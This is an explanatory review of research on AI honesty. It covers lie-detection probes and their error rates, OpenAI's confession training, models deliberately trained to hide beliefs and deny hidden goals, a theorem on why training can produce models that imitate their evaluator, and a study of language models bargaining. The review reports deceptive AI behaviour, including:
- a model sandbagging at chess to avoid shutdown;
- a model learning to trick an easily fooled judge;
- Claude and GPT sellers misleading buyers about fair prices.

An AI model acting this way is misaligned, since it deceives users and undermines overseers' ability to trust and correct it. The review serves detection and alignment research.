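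Training Gemma models to detect lies raised their score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but they reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The detectors seemed to learn what each setting looked like. For example, training on cases where a model falsely denied one ability helped them detect a model that deliberately played bad chess to avoid being shut down, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

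### Training a model to confess

Developers can also try to make models more honest. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results from instructions that encouraged honesty and from further training on general examples that discouraged deception.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. In training, the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, as judged by another model, and an admission never reduces the reward for the main answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a quarter of the training used this procedure.

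The method tries to remove the conflict of interest that makes cheap talk unreliable. It puts the model in Sally's position when she wanted the job that suited her ability and so had no reason to exaggerate.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but it marked the first sentence as 12 words when it had 11. In its confession, the model reported that it had not followed the instruction.

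OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8 per cent if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some tests of cheating the model confessed to nearly 90 per cent of violations.

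Nearly all the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A confession that reports no problems is therefore better evidence against a lie than against an honest mistake.

OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model learned to trick the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI explains that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The experiments were small, so the result may not hold with much more training.

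### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a program that looks for signs of lying in the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, so it doesn't depend on a confession. To test probes and other detectors, Cooney, Africa and Irving built models whose beliefs they could check in more than one way (*Did you lie?*, 2026).

One of their models had learned to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form *allée*. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender, although it wrote in its reasoning that it did. The translation is useful evidence because it reveals the belief without a direct question. On new tasks of this kind, the two versions of the model acted on the belief in 60 and 78 per cent of cases.

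Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. They compared how well detectors caught these trained lies and lies that ordinary models told because their instructions encouraged lying. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

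| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the lying model's belief. On instructed lies, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The poor results on trained lies fit those from Liars' Bench, where both older kinds of detector often performed close to chance.

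In a well-known 2025 result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe in the first row caught at least 96 per cent of lies while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues also found a mistake in how the published code set the alarm threshold. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were lies, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct. People can still use such a detector to choose which answers to examine, but an alarm alone doesn't show that the model lied.

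In October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on trained lies. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, and the strongest probe took input from many words and several layers of the model at once. The key test used two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, though only one of them had it, so nobody could tell the lie from the honest answer by reading the words. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and raised false alarms on 3 per cent of the honest denials.

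An alarm from this probe multiplies the odds of a lie by 94/3, or about 31. If one denial in a hundred is a lie, an alarm raises the probability of a lie from 1 per cent to 24 per cent. If the listener already thinks, from other evidence, that a lie is as likely as not, an alarm raises the probability to 97 per cent.

The probe was trained mainly on cases where a model contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so its success with hidden goals suggests that it detects features that aren't specific to that kind of lie. But the researchers gave these models their goals deliberately, and Cooney and colleagues warn that lies that arise naturally in training may look different inside a model. They also did not train their models to evade detectors, which would be a harder test.

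### Why correct feedback may not produce an honest model

Developers would need lie detectors less if they could train models to be honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honesty. Latent knowledge here concerns facts that the developers can't observe but the model may have worked out.

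They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the model's best guess. In symbols, the answer *y* to a question about a quantity *Y* is honest if, for every other possible value *z*,

P(*Y* = *y* | what the model observes) ≥ P(*Y* = *z* | what the model observes)

where P is the model's own probability.

Suppose a model has to say whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. In training, the programs are simple and the engineer is always right. The model could learn to report its own best guess or to predict what the engineer will say, and either policy would earn full marks. If a later program had a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, an honest model would report it, but a model that had learned to predict the engineer would call the program correct.

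The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a training method does not distinguish between models that perform equally well in training, and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. Then the method may produce a model that imitates the evaluator, even if every mark the evaluator gave in training was correct.

Friedl and colleagues also prove the stronger result that if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, any model capable enough to earn the highest possible reward will imitate the evaluator. If the engineer wrongly marks 20 programs out of 1,000 in a way the model can learn, a model that always knows the truth and reports it scores 980, while one that predicts the engineer's marks scores 1,000.

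The main theorem shows that a dishonest model is possible, but doesn't show that one is likely. It covers methods that use only behavioural evidence. A method that also used evidence from inside the model, as probes do, might give reason to prefer the honest model. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction but don't offer a solution.

### When honesty and truthfulness coincide

The same paper proves that a model's honest answers are exactly the true ones if the model is capable enough and has enough information. Friedl and colleagues illustrate these conditions with an example of two football referees who must decide whether a player is offside.

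The first referee trusts his linesmen, who are right 99 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, he makes an honest error because he lacks the information to do better. The second referee's linesmen are always right, but he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes, so he ignores them. He also makes an honest error, but because he misunderstands his situation.

The theorem rules out both problems by assuming that the model observes enough to identify the right answer and that it is close to "robustly capable", meaning it would choose the best policy however conditions changed. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that such a model must have learned an accurate picture of how its environment works. As this picture improves, the model eventually gives the right answer a probability above one half, and from then on its best guess is correct.

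The theorem also assumes that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables and understand the questions in the same way, and that the model does not misread its inputs. The model's answer must affect only its reward, and the best policy must depend on conditions in the world. Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments.

### What a capable model's falsehood implies

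If a model meets these conditions and makes a false statement, the statement isn't an honest mistake. The model may be trying to mislead, or it may have learned to produce answers an evaluator would accept.

Real models meet the conditions only approximately, so the conclusion applies to them as a matter of degree. Suppose a model lies in answer to 1 per cent of questions and every lie is false. The table shows how likely a false answer is to be a lie, depending on how often the model is wrong when it answers honestly.

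| Error rate when honest | Chance that a false answer is a lie |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The model lies equally often in every row. As it becomes more capable, it makes fewer honest errors, so lies make up a larger share of its false statements.

This reasoning works only if the listener already knows that the answer is false. If the listener can't check the answer, the theorem implies that either the model is not being honest, or it is right and the listener is wrong. The model's ability makes an honest mistake less likely, but it doesn't help the listener tell a bluff from their own error.

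As with answer keys, the listener needs the model's error rate on similar questions, not its average error rate. The theorem shows that an ability threshold exists but doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular model has passed it. A user who catches a strong model in a falsehood therefore has reason to suspect a lie, and should check whether the model had the information it needed and how it answers the question in a neutral conversation.

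### Models that bargain with each other

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty about belief by giving a model a private fact and observing what it says about that fact. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) did this with pairs of models that bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a private minimum price and the buyer a private maximum. If the minimum is $1 and the maximum is $2, any price between them benefits both sides, and $1.50 splits the $1 gain equally.

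The buyer and seller had up to six rounds, and in each round both sent a message and an offer at the same time. In some games, each side was told both limits. In others, the seller was told both, while the buyer was told only its own limit and the range from which the seller's was drawn. Each of five models played 80 games against a copy of itself under each condition.

GPT-5.2 then rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lying, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. GPT-5.2 also rated how much the uninformed side believed the informed side's claims, where 2 meant weighing them critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

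| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed buyer's trust | Seller's share of the gain when both know both limits | Seller's share when only the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 48% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 44% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 43% | 42% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues report average ratings rather than the share of sellers who lied. Outright lies were rare, and sellers more often misled buyers or withheld information. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice offered it at $1.95 and called this a fair price. The buyers' average rating was slightly on the trusting side of 2, the neutral score.

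The informed sellers got less than half of the gain, although game theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of it. They did no better than when the buyer knew their limit, and four of the five models did clearly worse. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller did better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed side's ambitious offers moved the price in its favour, and that the informed side's misleading claims were not convincing enough to move it back.

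The sellers' dishonesty did not earn them the advantage that theory predicts, but this doesn't show that they would have earned more by being honest. The study compared sellers with different information, not honest sellers with dishonest ones. A seller who openly stated its lowest price might have earned even less.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible, without rewarding it for lying. Training only the seller raised the average price by 35 or 47 per cent of the available gain, depending on the training method, and lowered the seller's honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money.

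But the extra profit may not have come from the lies. When one model learned to play both sides, its messages stayed about as bland as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. The two sides also reached fewer deals, so together they earned less than before training.
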